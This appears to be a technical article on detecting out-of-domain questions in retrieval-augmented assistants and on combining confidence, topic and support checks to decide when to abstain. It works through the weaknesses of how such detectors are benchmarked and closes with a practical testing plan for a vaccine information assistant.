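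| Outside questions per 1,000 | Caught | Proper questions refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Kamath and colleagues used an even mixture in their main test, as in the last row. An operator who receives few outside questions needs a much lower false-refusal rate than one might infer from such a test. With 50 outside questions per 1,000, cutting the false-refusal rate to 1% would leave 9.5 false refusals, and the detector would still catch 40 of the 50 outside questions if recall fell to 80%.

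A detector whose flags are wrong half the time can still be worth using if errors are much worse than abstaining. Suppose the assistant answers proper questions correctly 95% of the time, and an error is again ten times as bad as abstaining. A flagged question has an even chance of being outside. If the assistant answers outside questions wrongly with probability *w*, its chance of answering a flagged question correctly is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (1 − *w*). This falls below the threshold of 0.9 when *w* is above 0.15, so abstaining can be worthwhile even if the assistant answers most outside questions correctly. With only 10 outside questions per 1,000, *w* has to be above 0.36 for abstaining to be worthwhile.

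A flag can trigger a slower check that reads the passages, rather than an immediate refusal, so that the 47.5 proper questions that were flagged could still be answered. With the detector in the second row, this check would run on 95 questions instead of 1,000. It would not run on outside questions that the detector missed, which include most of the near ones if the detector measures only distance.

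### Combining confidence with foreignness

A system should abstain both when it is likely to be wrong about a familiar question and when a question is outside its domain. Researchers call this problem selective classification with out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and have studied it mainly with images. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) sorts inputs into three groups: familiar inputs that the classifier gets right, familiar inputs that it gets wrong, and outside inputs. An ordinary OOD detector tries to separate the outside inputs from both familiar groups, but a system deciding whether to abstain needs to separate the inputs that the classifier gets right from the other two groups.

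A better OOD detector can therefore lead to worse decisions. Xia and Bouganis tested the energy score on a classifier of 200 kinds of object. Its average AUROC for detecting outside images was 0.921, against 0.910 for the classifier's highest probability. But its AUROC for separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones was 0.821, against 0.904. Energy gave wrongly classified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which helps in a test of OOD detection but not when the aim is to avoid errors.

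These researchers penalize every accepted outside input, while Kamath and colleagues give credit for a correct answer to an outside question. Both choices suit their tasks, because a pet classifier has no correct label for a photo of a car, but a language model can correctly answer a question about soup. A vaccine assistant that must stay on its subject is closer to the pet classifier in this respect.

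#### Two ways to combine the scores

Confidence alone isn't enough to decide when to abstain, because a classifier divides all of its probability among the classes it was trained on. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given two blurry photos. The first has a 45% chance of showing a cat, 45% a dog and 10% a fox, while the second has a 5% chance of showing a cat, 5% a dog and 90% a fox. Even an ideal classifier would give both photos a 50% probability of being a cat, so its confidence would be the same for each.

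Xia and Bouganis combine confidence *S*<sub>1</sub>, here with a maximum of 1, and a familiarity score *S*<sub>2</sub>, which is lower for outside inputs, into a single score that is higher for inputs the system should accept:

*C* = −(1 − *S*<sub>1</sub>) (1 + exp(−*b*(*S*<sub>2</sub> − *a*)))

They set *a* three standard deviations below the average familiarity of known inputs, and *b* to one divided by the standard deviation. For an input of average familiarity, the second factor is about 1.05, so confidence almost entirely determines the score. For an input five standard deviations below average, the factor is about 8.4. If both inputs have a confidence of 0.95, the first scores about −0.05 and the second about −0.42.

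This formula improves detection of outside images with almost no loss in separating right answers from wrong ones, and it does little harm when the familiarity score is poor. But whenever confidence is 1, the formula gives a score of zero, the best possible value, however foreign the input. A vaccine assistant would therefore answer a question about lentil soup if its language model's confidence were 1.

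Adding the two scores avoids this. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule. In simplified notation, the system should abstain when

*c*<sub>error</sub> (1 − *p*) + *c*<sub>outside</sub> *R* > *c*<sub>abstain</sub>

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer if the question is inside the domain, and *R* is the outside-to-inside likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend. This is the cost rule if *c*<sub>outside</sub> is zero, and it depends only on *R* if *c*<sub>error</sub> is zero.

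The constant *c*<sub>outside</sub> also depends on how common outside questions are. Suppose an error costs 10, answering an outside question costs 10, refusing an inside question costs 1, and 5% of questions are outside. Then *c*<sub>outside</sub> is 10 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.53. With these costs and invented values of *p* and *R*, the assistant should abstain when the total is above 1:

| Question | *p* | *R* | Total | Decision |
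|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Answer |
| Lentil soup | 0.99 | 1,000 | 526 | Abstain |
| Vaccine storage, *R* estimated from topic | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.61 | Answer |
| Vaccine storage, *R* estimated from support | 0.95 | 10 | 5.8 | Abstain |

The rule handles the soup question correctly even though the model's confidence is high. On the storage question, the rule's decision depends on what the estimate of *R* measures. Even an optimal formula can give the wrong decision if the score doesn't reflect the boundary the operator cares about.

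Estimating *R* is the main difficulty. *SCOD* (2024) proves that no method can reliably learn this task from inside data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest learning from an unlabelled mixture of inputs collected after deployment, together with a small sample known to be inside. An operator could use chat logs as the mixture.

In their image tests, learning from such a mixture often gave the best results when the outside inputs resembled those in the test. When they didn't, scores computed from inside data alone often did better. The additive rule was also more sensitive to a poor foreignness score. With one such score and images of textures, the additive rule's area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.461, compared with 0.355 for Xia and Bouganis's formula and 0.350 for confidence alone.

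### Combining a topic check with a support check

For a RAG assistant, it is probably most useful to combine a topic check with a support check. The topic check can use distance or a written scope. In the support check, a language model judges whether the retrieved passages contain an answer.

Consider 1,000 questions: 900 that the knowledge base supports, 50 that are on topic but unsupported, and 50 that are off topic and unsupported. Suppose the topic check flags 95% of off-topic questions and 1% of the others. For the support check, take the error rates of Joren and colleagues' best judge, which rejected 4 of 62 sufficient contexts and accepted 4 of 53 insufficient ones. If the two checks make independent errors, the results are roughly as follows:

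| Refuse when | Supported questions refused | On-topic unsupported caught | Off-topic caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic check flags the question | 9 | 0 or 1 | 48 |
| The support check flags it | 58 | 46 | 46 |
| Either check flags it | 66 | 46 | 50 |
| Both checks flag it | 1 | 0 | 44 |

Joren and colleagues chose difficult questions, so a support check might do better on ordinary ones. Even so, adding a topic check to a support check catches few extra questions in the table. The topic check is useful mainly because it is fast enough to run first and avoid a slow call to a language model, and because it helps the assistant explain a refusal.

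Running the topic check first creates a problem for questions like "What is ivermectin?", which the knowledge base can answer although a topic check may flag it. The operator can set the topic threshold so that the check stops only very remote questions, such as the one about soup, and leave the rest to the support check. The two verdicts then determine the reply:

| | Passages support an answer | Passages don't support an answer |
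|---|---|---|
| On topic | Answer from the passages | Say that the assistant couldn't find this in its sources, and suggest who might know |
| Off topic | Answer, unless the operator's policy forbids it | Say what the assistant covers, and redirect the person if possible |

If the message is too vague for either check, the assistant should ask what the person means before it refuses. A separate policy check can still block any reply.

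Some messages need a prepared response that takes priority over both checks. If someone tells a substance-use assistant that a friend has taken too many pills and won't wake up, the assistant should tell them to call emergency services, whatever the passages contain. Giving its ordinary refusal instead would be the worst mistake the assistant could make.

A support check can also pass a false answer if the passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, so that the model should abstain. Prompt-based abstention failed in the small models it studied. Two of its five methods also have the model answer without the passages, for comparison. For the vaccine assistant, a conflict between the answers with and without passages could reveal the outdated passage on doses. It could also wrongly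 cast doubt on last week's passage about the autumn vaccine, which is newer than the model's training. The operator should probably use such conflicts to choose passages for an expert to review, not to refuse questions automatically.

The wording of an abstention also matters. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, which might include "I'm not certain, but I think it's about −70 °C." For a vaccine assistant, that reply should count as an unsupported answer, because a pharmacist could still act on the number.

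## How detectors are tested and what the tests miss

Researchers test a detector with questions that count as outside the domain, and the results can differ greatly depending on where those questions come from. In *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks* (2025), an earlier version of *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues trained several detectors on vaccine questions and questions from unrelated domains, then tested each one, with its settings unchanged, on three sets of questions. All figures are percentages.

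| Detector | Accuracy on vaccine questions mixed with other domains | 4chan messages flagged | GPT-4o attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rule, t-test selection | 98.5 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| Logistic regression, variance selection | 98.1 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| Box rule, t-test selection | 94.2 | 74.2 | 83.2 |
| Overlapping clouds, variance selection | 93.7 | 76.8 | 73.0 |

The two detectors that score best in the first column score worst in the others. An operator who read only the first column would choose the ball rule, which missed almost half of the generated attacks. The tests in the last two columns contain no inside questions, so they can't measure false refusals. The box rule may score well on them partly because it refuses almost everything unfamiliar.

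### Four sources of outside questions

| Source | What the test measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | Whether the detector can tell two collections apart | Some "outside" questions may be answerable |
| Held-out requests | Whether it notices close relatives of supported requests | The labels follow a list, not the knowledge base |
| Generated questions | Whether it catches what the generator's prompt describes | The detector can learn to recognise generated text |
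| Labelled user logs | How it does with the people who used that service at that time | Labelling is slow, and outside questions may be rare |

It is easy to take out-of-domain test questions from another dataset, but they usually differ from the in-domain questions in style as well as subject. A detector could separate medical exam questions from web searches by length alone.

Held-out requests, such as the banking intents that Zhang and colleagues removed, avoid much of this problem because the inside and outside requests come from the same collection. But every held-out request belongs to a category that somebody thought to write, so these tests don't include the unexpected requests that users also make.

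Generated questions depend heavily on the prompt. For the attacks in the table above, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmful queries that the chatbot should not answer. Its first attempts were too wordy, so they added instructions to make the queries shorter and more like 4chan posts. Without that change, a detector could have done well just by flagging long messages. An operator can check for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier on length and punctuation only. The test is too easy if this classifier reliably separates the questions the chatbot should answer from those it should not.

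Logs provide the most realistic questions, but how representative they are depends on when they were collected. The 4chan messages are real, but they come from an organised attack, so they are little help in judging how well a detector performs on an ordinary day.

#### Copies of the inside questions

Questions inside the domain can also be too easy. A ball rule with a radius of 0.01 accepts little beyond near-copies of its training questions, yet one such rule reached 93.7% accuracy on a mixture of vaccine questions and GPT-4o attacks.

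The published percentages fit a test set of 206 questions, with 103 inside the domain and 103 attacks. The rule found a nearby training question for 43.7% of the test set, or 90 questions. If it accepted those 90 and refused all 103 attacks, it was right on 193 of 206, which matches the published 93.7%. So about 90 of the 103 inside questions probably had a near-copy in the training data.

When researchers split a dataset at random, copies and light rewordings of the same question can end up on both sides of the split. This would help explain why a ball rule refused about half of the in-domain questions once GPT-4o had reworded them. Grouping the rewordings first and keeping each group on one side is safer.

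### Labels taken from the name of a dataset

Li and colleagues counted every question from BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions, as outside their PubMed knowledge base, even though BioASQ's experts base their answers on PubMed articles. If the knowledge base included those articles' abstracts, it probably supported answers to many of these questions.

The paper describes the knowledge base as abstracts from the biomedical literature but doesn't report how many it indexed or check whether they include the abstracts behind the BioASQ answers. So the labels may be wrong, but nobody has shown that they are.

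Wrong labels could explain part of the poor result on BioASQ, where maximum similarity had an AUROC of 0.657. Suppose a share *w* of the supposedly outside questions are really inside, and that they score like other inside questions. Each of them has an even chance of scoring higher than a random inside question. If *A* is the AUROC on the questions that really are outside, the test will report

*A*<sub>reported</sub> = (1 − *w*) *A* + 0.5 *w*

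A reported AUROC of 0.657 could therefore come from a detector whose true AUROC is 0.657, if none of the test labels are wrong, or 0.8, if 48% of them are. A perfect detector would score 0.657 if 69% of the labels were wrong.

If the last possibility were right, a perfect detector at a threshold with 5% false refusals would flag all of the 31% of BioASQ questions that were really outside the domain and 5% of the rest, or about 35% in total. Maximum similarity flagged only 17%, so on this simple model, wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

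However, the assumption behind the model may be wrong. The inside questions came from PubMedQA, which was built from PubMed, so each probably has one abstract that matches it very closely. An expert's question in BioASQ may match its source less closely and still be answerable. A detector could then score above 0.5 by telling the two datasets apart, even if every BioASQ question were inside. This might also be why maximum similarity, which uses only the closest abstract, did better here than the energy score, which uses 32.

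Since BioASQ lists the articles behind its answers, someone with the original index could look them up and settle much of this.

The textbook results raise a similar doubt. Li and colleagues counted medical exam questions from MMLU and from Indian entrance exams as outside their textbook collection, though medical textbooks surely answer some of them. The paper defines relevance by whether the documents improve the chance of a correct answer, but its test labels depend only on which dataset a question came from.

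#### Attacks that the chatbot should answer

GPT-4o's attacks have the same problem. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give two examples, "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?" and a question about how the vaccines change DNA and lead to cancer. Both count as outside the domain because GPT-4o wrote them as attacks. But VIRA exists to answer people with these fears, and its experts probably wrote a suitable reply to each question. The test therefore counts it as an error when a detector correctly lets the microchip question through.

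The 4chan messages show how much such labels can distort a test. The team labelled 201 of them by hand, and the results imply that 47, or 23%, were answerable. Yet the tests on the larger 4chan collection seem to count every message as outside the domain. In one of these tests, a box rule using a different embedding model found training questions near only 0.3% of the messages. It therefore flagged nearly all of them, and its accuracy was 99.8%.

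If 23% of that larger collection is answerable too, a perfect detector would score about 77% on this test, while one that refused everything would score 100%. At the same rate, about 35 of the 150 "outside" questions in the team's study of RAG answers would be answerable. The team doesn't report how it chose the 201 messages, so the true share could be quite different.

### How borderline questions disappear

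*OffTopicEval* labels its questions much more carefully. Three annotators judged each of GPT-5's questions against the assistant's policies. The researchers kept only the questions that all three placed inside those policies and replaced any that an annotator judged outside them.

Keeping only the questions that all annotators agree on gives reliable labels, but it removes the questions an operator most needs to test. For example, "What is ivermectin?" would be removed if one annotator objected that ivermectin isn't a vaccine.

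In an invented example, GPT-5 writes 1,000 questions, 200 of them borderline. Each annotator judges a borderline question to be inside the domain with probability 0.7 and a clear one with probability 0.98, independently of the other annotators.

| | Borderline | Clear | Borderline share | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 200 | 800 | 20% | 7.6% |
| Unanimously inside | 69 | 753 | 8% | 4.3% |

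The last column is for an assistant that refuses 30% of borderline questions and 2% of clear ones. Requiring unanimity removes about two thirds of the borderline questions and makes the assistant look almost twice as good.

The outside questions in *OffTopicEval* are also far from the boundary, since they come from school and university exams. The disguised versions look closer, but the underlying question is still something like a physics problem. None of them resembles a mortgage question that a bank customer might ask the card-activation assistant.

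A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the disguises, and Mistral 24B classified 98.55% of them as keeping the original question. The models tested also included some from both families. Llama 3.3 70B refused 4% of the disguised questions, and Mistral 24B refused 76%. This gap may be unrelated to the two families' roles in preparing the questions, but the test is worth repeating with disguises written by a model from another family.

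In-domain and out-of-domain questions can be even easier to tell apart when both sets are generated. The lack of borderline questions probably explains some of the gap between Chua and colleagues' nearly perfect results on generated pairs and Lakara and colleagues' much weaker results on a bank's real queries.

#### Disagreement about answers

Researchers sometimes also remove disagreement from ratings of answers. In their study of RAG replies, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues started with ten annotators and dropped those who agreed least with the others, as they had preregistered. This left seven annotators for relevance and six for correctness.

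They also published the results with all ten annotators, which gave an average correctness of 4.33 for both inside and outside questions. Excluding some annotators raised the averages only slightly, to 4.43 for inside questions and 4.38 for outside questions.

The team and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging separately, disagreed about which replies were impossible to judge scientifically. The team set aside 18 and the model set aside 17, but only 12 replies were in both sets.

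### One AUROC for easy and hard questions

Pooling near and far questions can hide a detector's weakness. If a share π of the outside questions are far and the rest are near, the same share of the random pairs that AUROC compares contain a far question, so

AUROC<sub>mixed</sub> = π AUROC<sub>far</sub> + (1 − π) AUROC<sub>near</sub>

On PubMed, Li and colleagues report an AUROC for the energy score of 0.9989 on CommonsenseQA, which is far, and 0.5818 on BioASQ, which they treat as near. Mixing the two gives these results for a single, unchanged detector:

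| Share of far questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.582 |
| 50% | 0.790 |
| 90% | 0.957 |
| 99% | 0.995 |

Almost any detector will look excellent if enough of the outside questions in the test are far from the domain, such as requests for soup recipes. If 95% of them are far, a detector that ranks every far question correctly and every near one incorrectly still has an AUROC of 0.95.

Averaging over datasets, which weights them equally, has the same effect. On PubMed, the energy score's mean AUROC is 0.833 over all six outside datasets, but 0.671 over the three near ones and 0.996 over the three far ones. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each dataset separately.

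Their separate figures also show where entropy and energy differ. On BioASQ, the two scores have the same AUROC to four decimal places. Entropy does much worse overall only because it misses some of the remote questions that energy catches. A pooled figure would show a large gap between the two scores without showing that neither is much use on BioASQ.

The formula also applies to recall, which is an average over outside questions too, but not to precision.

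### Doing better than refusing everything

Every test should include two trivial detectors, one that refuses every question and one that answers every question. On the 201 hand-labelled 4chan messages, several of the results from Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues are no better than those of a detector that refuses every question.

The cube and box rules with variance selection both had an accuracy of 0.766. The paper also reports that, under these two rules, 0.0% of messages had a training question nearby, so both rules refused all 201 messages. Their accuracy is therefore the share of messages that were outside the domain. The only count that fits is 154 of 201, so both rules wrongly refused the other 47, which were answerable.

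The ball rule with t-test selection, at 0.761, was right on 153 messages. It found a neighbour for only one message (0.5%). That message must have been outside the domain and wrongly accepted, because rejecting every message would have been right on 154.

The box rule with t-test selection had the highest accuracy in the paper's comparison, 0.771. It classified 155 messages correctly, one more than refusing every message would have. Logistic regression had a much lower accuracy, 0.582, but it was at least an attempt to separate the two groups. The paper notes that few of the 4chan messages had neighbours and describes its neural-network method as more stable for that reason, although that method's accuracy was only 0.622.

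Balanced accuracy makes such results easier to spot. It is the average of the share of inside questions accepted and the share of outside questions flagged, so a detector that refuses every question scores 50%, whatever the mix of inside and outside questions.

The classes are even more unbalanced in *OffTopicEval*, which tests each assistant on 50 in-domain questions and 3,351 plain off-topic ones. An assistant that refused every question would be 98.5% accurate. The benchmark avoids this problem by using a harmonic mean, which would be zero for that assistant.

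Fifty inside questions are still few for judging one assistant. Even if it accepts all 50, its actual false-refusal rate could be almost 6%. The benchmark's averages over 21 assistants are more precise, but an operator who runs only the hotel-comparison assistant can't rely on them.

### Which outside questions may set the threshold

A threshold can come from inside questions alone, as when Li and colleagues fix the false-refusal rate at 5%. If the developer also uses outside questions, the result depends on which ones. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for inside questions, 1 for near ones and 5 for far ones. The developer could choose the threshold in three ways:

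| Threshold chosen with | Threshold | False refusals | Near questions caught | Far questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside questions only, 5% refused | 1.64 | 5% | 26% | Almost all |
| Inside and far questions | 2.5 | 0.6% | 7% | 99% |
| Inside and near questions | 0.5 | 31% | 69% | Almost all |

Each of the second and third thresholds gives equal error rates on the two groups of questions used to choose it. The detector is the same in every row, but it would catch very few near questions in use if tuned on far ones, and would refuse almost a third of in-domain questions if tuned on near ones.

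Far questions also do little to help a developer choose between scores. For PubMed, maximum similarity and energy both had AUROCs of 0.998 on TruthfulQA, so a developer who tested only on those questions would have no reason to prefer either. On the Indian entrance exams, maximum similarity was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.744 for energy.

The questions used for tuning should not come from the same source as those in the final test, unless real traffic will come from that source too. Kamath and colleagues follow this rule by separating known from unknown outside datasets.

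It is just as important to test detectors on in-domain questions they weren't trained on. The neural-network method in Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues adapts a language model to pull vaccine questions into tight clusters and push outside questions away from them. It then sets its threshold so that 95% of the vaccine questions it was trained on pass. Because training pulled those questions together, new vaccine questions will probably pass less than 95% of the time.

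Choosing a prompt is also a kind of tuning. The team tried eight ways of using GPT-4o as a detector on the same 300 questions, 150 inside the domain and 150 outside it. The main prompt classified 215 correctly, and a majority vote over five runs of it got 216. Three other prompts got 210, 210 and 213. With 300 questions, gaps this small could easily be chance, and the best method's score will tend to slightly overstate its accuracy.

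The best prompt also depends on the mix of questions:

| Prompt | Outside questions caught | Inside questions refused | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 89 of 150 | 24 of 150 | 215 |
| First alternative | 73 of 150 | 13 of 150 | 210 |

With 50 outside questions in every 1,000, the main prompt would catch about 30 of them and refuse 152 proper questions. The alternative would catch about 24 and refuse 82. Most operators would accept missing five or six more outside questions to avoid 70 false refusals, but the test's even mixture of outside and proper questions favours the main prompt.

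### Measuring the service as well as the detector

All the tests so far are offline, meaning that researchers run the detector on a fixed set of labelled questions. Online measures come from the working service, such as how often it abstains, how often users rephrase a question, and how often they ask for a human. Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, a study of virtual assistants deployed through IBM, use both kinds. (Li and colleagues use the same words differently: their "online" test checks one question as it arrives, and their "offline" test checks a batch.)

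An offline test shows which of a detector's decisions were right, but only for the questions in the test set. Online measures cover whatever people actually ask, usually without labels, so a change in the abstention rate is hard to interpret. For example, if abstentions fall from 100 to 60 in every 1,000 conversations after an update, the new detector may have stopped 40 false refusals or let through 40 bad answers.

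An operator can compare two detectors by running both on the same questions, with only one controlling the replies, and labelling the questions on which they disagree. This takes far less work than labelling every question, and it shows which detector does better where they differ. It can't find out-of-domain questions that both detectors miss.

Even a thorough test of the detector leaves out the harm that its mistakes cause, which depends on the model that writes the answers. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested their substance-use assistant with two answering models, on 75 inside and 75 outside questions. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5:

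| Answering model | Relevance, inside | Relevance, outside | Correctness, inside | Correctness, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.19 | 2.16 | 4.87 | 4.81 |
| GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.41 | 4.84 | 4.41 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, replies to out-of-domain questions were much less relevant than replies to in-domain questions, but about as correct. With GPT-4o, relevance improved greatly, but correctness was significantly lower for out-of-domain questions. This may be because GPT-3.5 Turbo more often replied that it had no answer, which is correct but not very relevant. Changing the answering model changed the kind of mistake a detector would need to prevent, so an operator who upgrades the model should rate the answers again.

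### A test for the vaccine assistant

The operator of the vaccine assistant could avoid most of these problems with a test of moderate size.

1. **Start from real questions.** Draw them at random from the logs, over several weeks. Before launch, questions from a pilot or a telephone helpline are the best substitute. Generated questions can supplement rare types, but should have their own results.
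2. **Give each question two labels.** One records whether it is on the declared subject and the other whether the knowledge base supports an answer. For the second, annotators should search the documents themselves, since the assistant's retriever may miss a passage.
3. **Keep every annotator's vote.** If two of five annotators think that a question is unsupported, record two of five. The operator can then report the refusal rate for unanimous and disputed questions separately, and discuss the disputed ones when revising the scope.
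4. **Set the threshold on separate questions.** Group rewordings together before splitting the data, and keep the final test out of every decision about prompts, scores and settings.
5. **Report near and far questions apart.** Give recall for each, alongside the false-refusal rate and the results of refusing and answering everything. Then weight the rates by the mix of questions in the logs.
6. **Rate the answers too.** Have people judge whether each reply addresses the question and whether the passages support it, including replies to questions that the detector wrongly let through. For a sample of refused questions, generate the answer anyway, without showing it to the user, to see what the refusal prevented.

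This does not require much labelling. Suppose the logs hold 10,000 questions and the detector flagged 400 of them. Annotators label 200 of the flagged questions and find that 120 are outside the domain. They also label 400 of the 9,600 unflagged questions and find that 8 are outside. These samples imply that the detector caught about 240 outside questions and missed about 192, so its recall is roughly 56%. It also wrongly flagged about 160 in-domain questions, or 1.7% of all in-domain questions.

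The recall estimate is much less certain than the false-refusal rate because it depends on those 8 questions. Given chance variation in that sample alone, recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. To narrow the range, the annotators should spend most of their extra time on questions the detector let through, starting with those closest to the threshold, and weight each group by its share of the logs.
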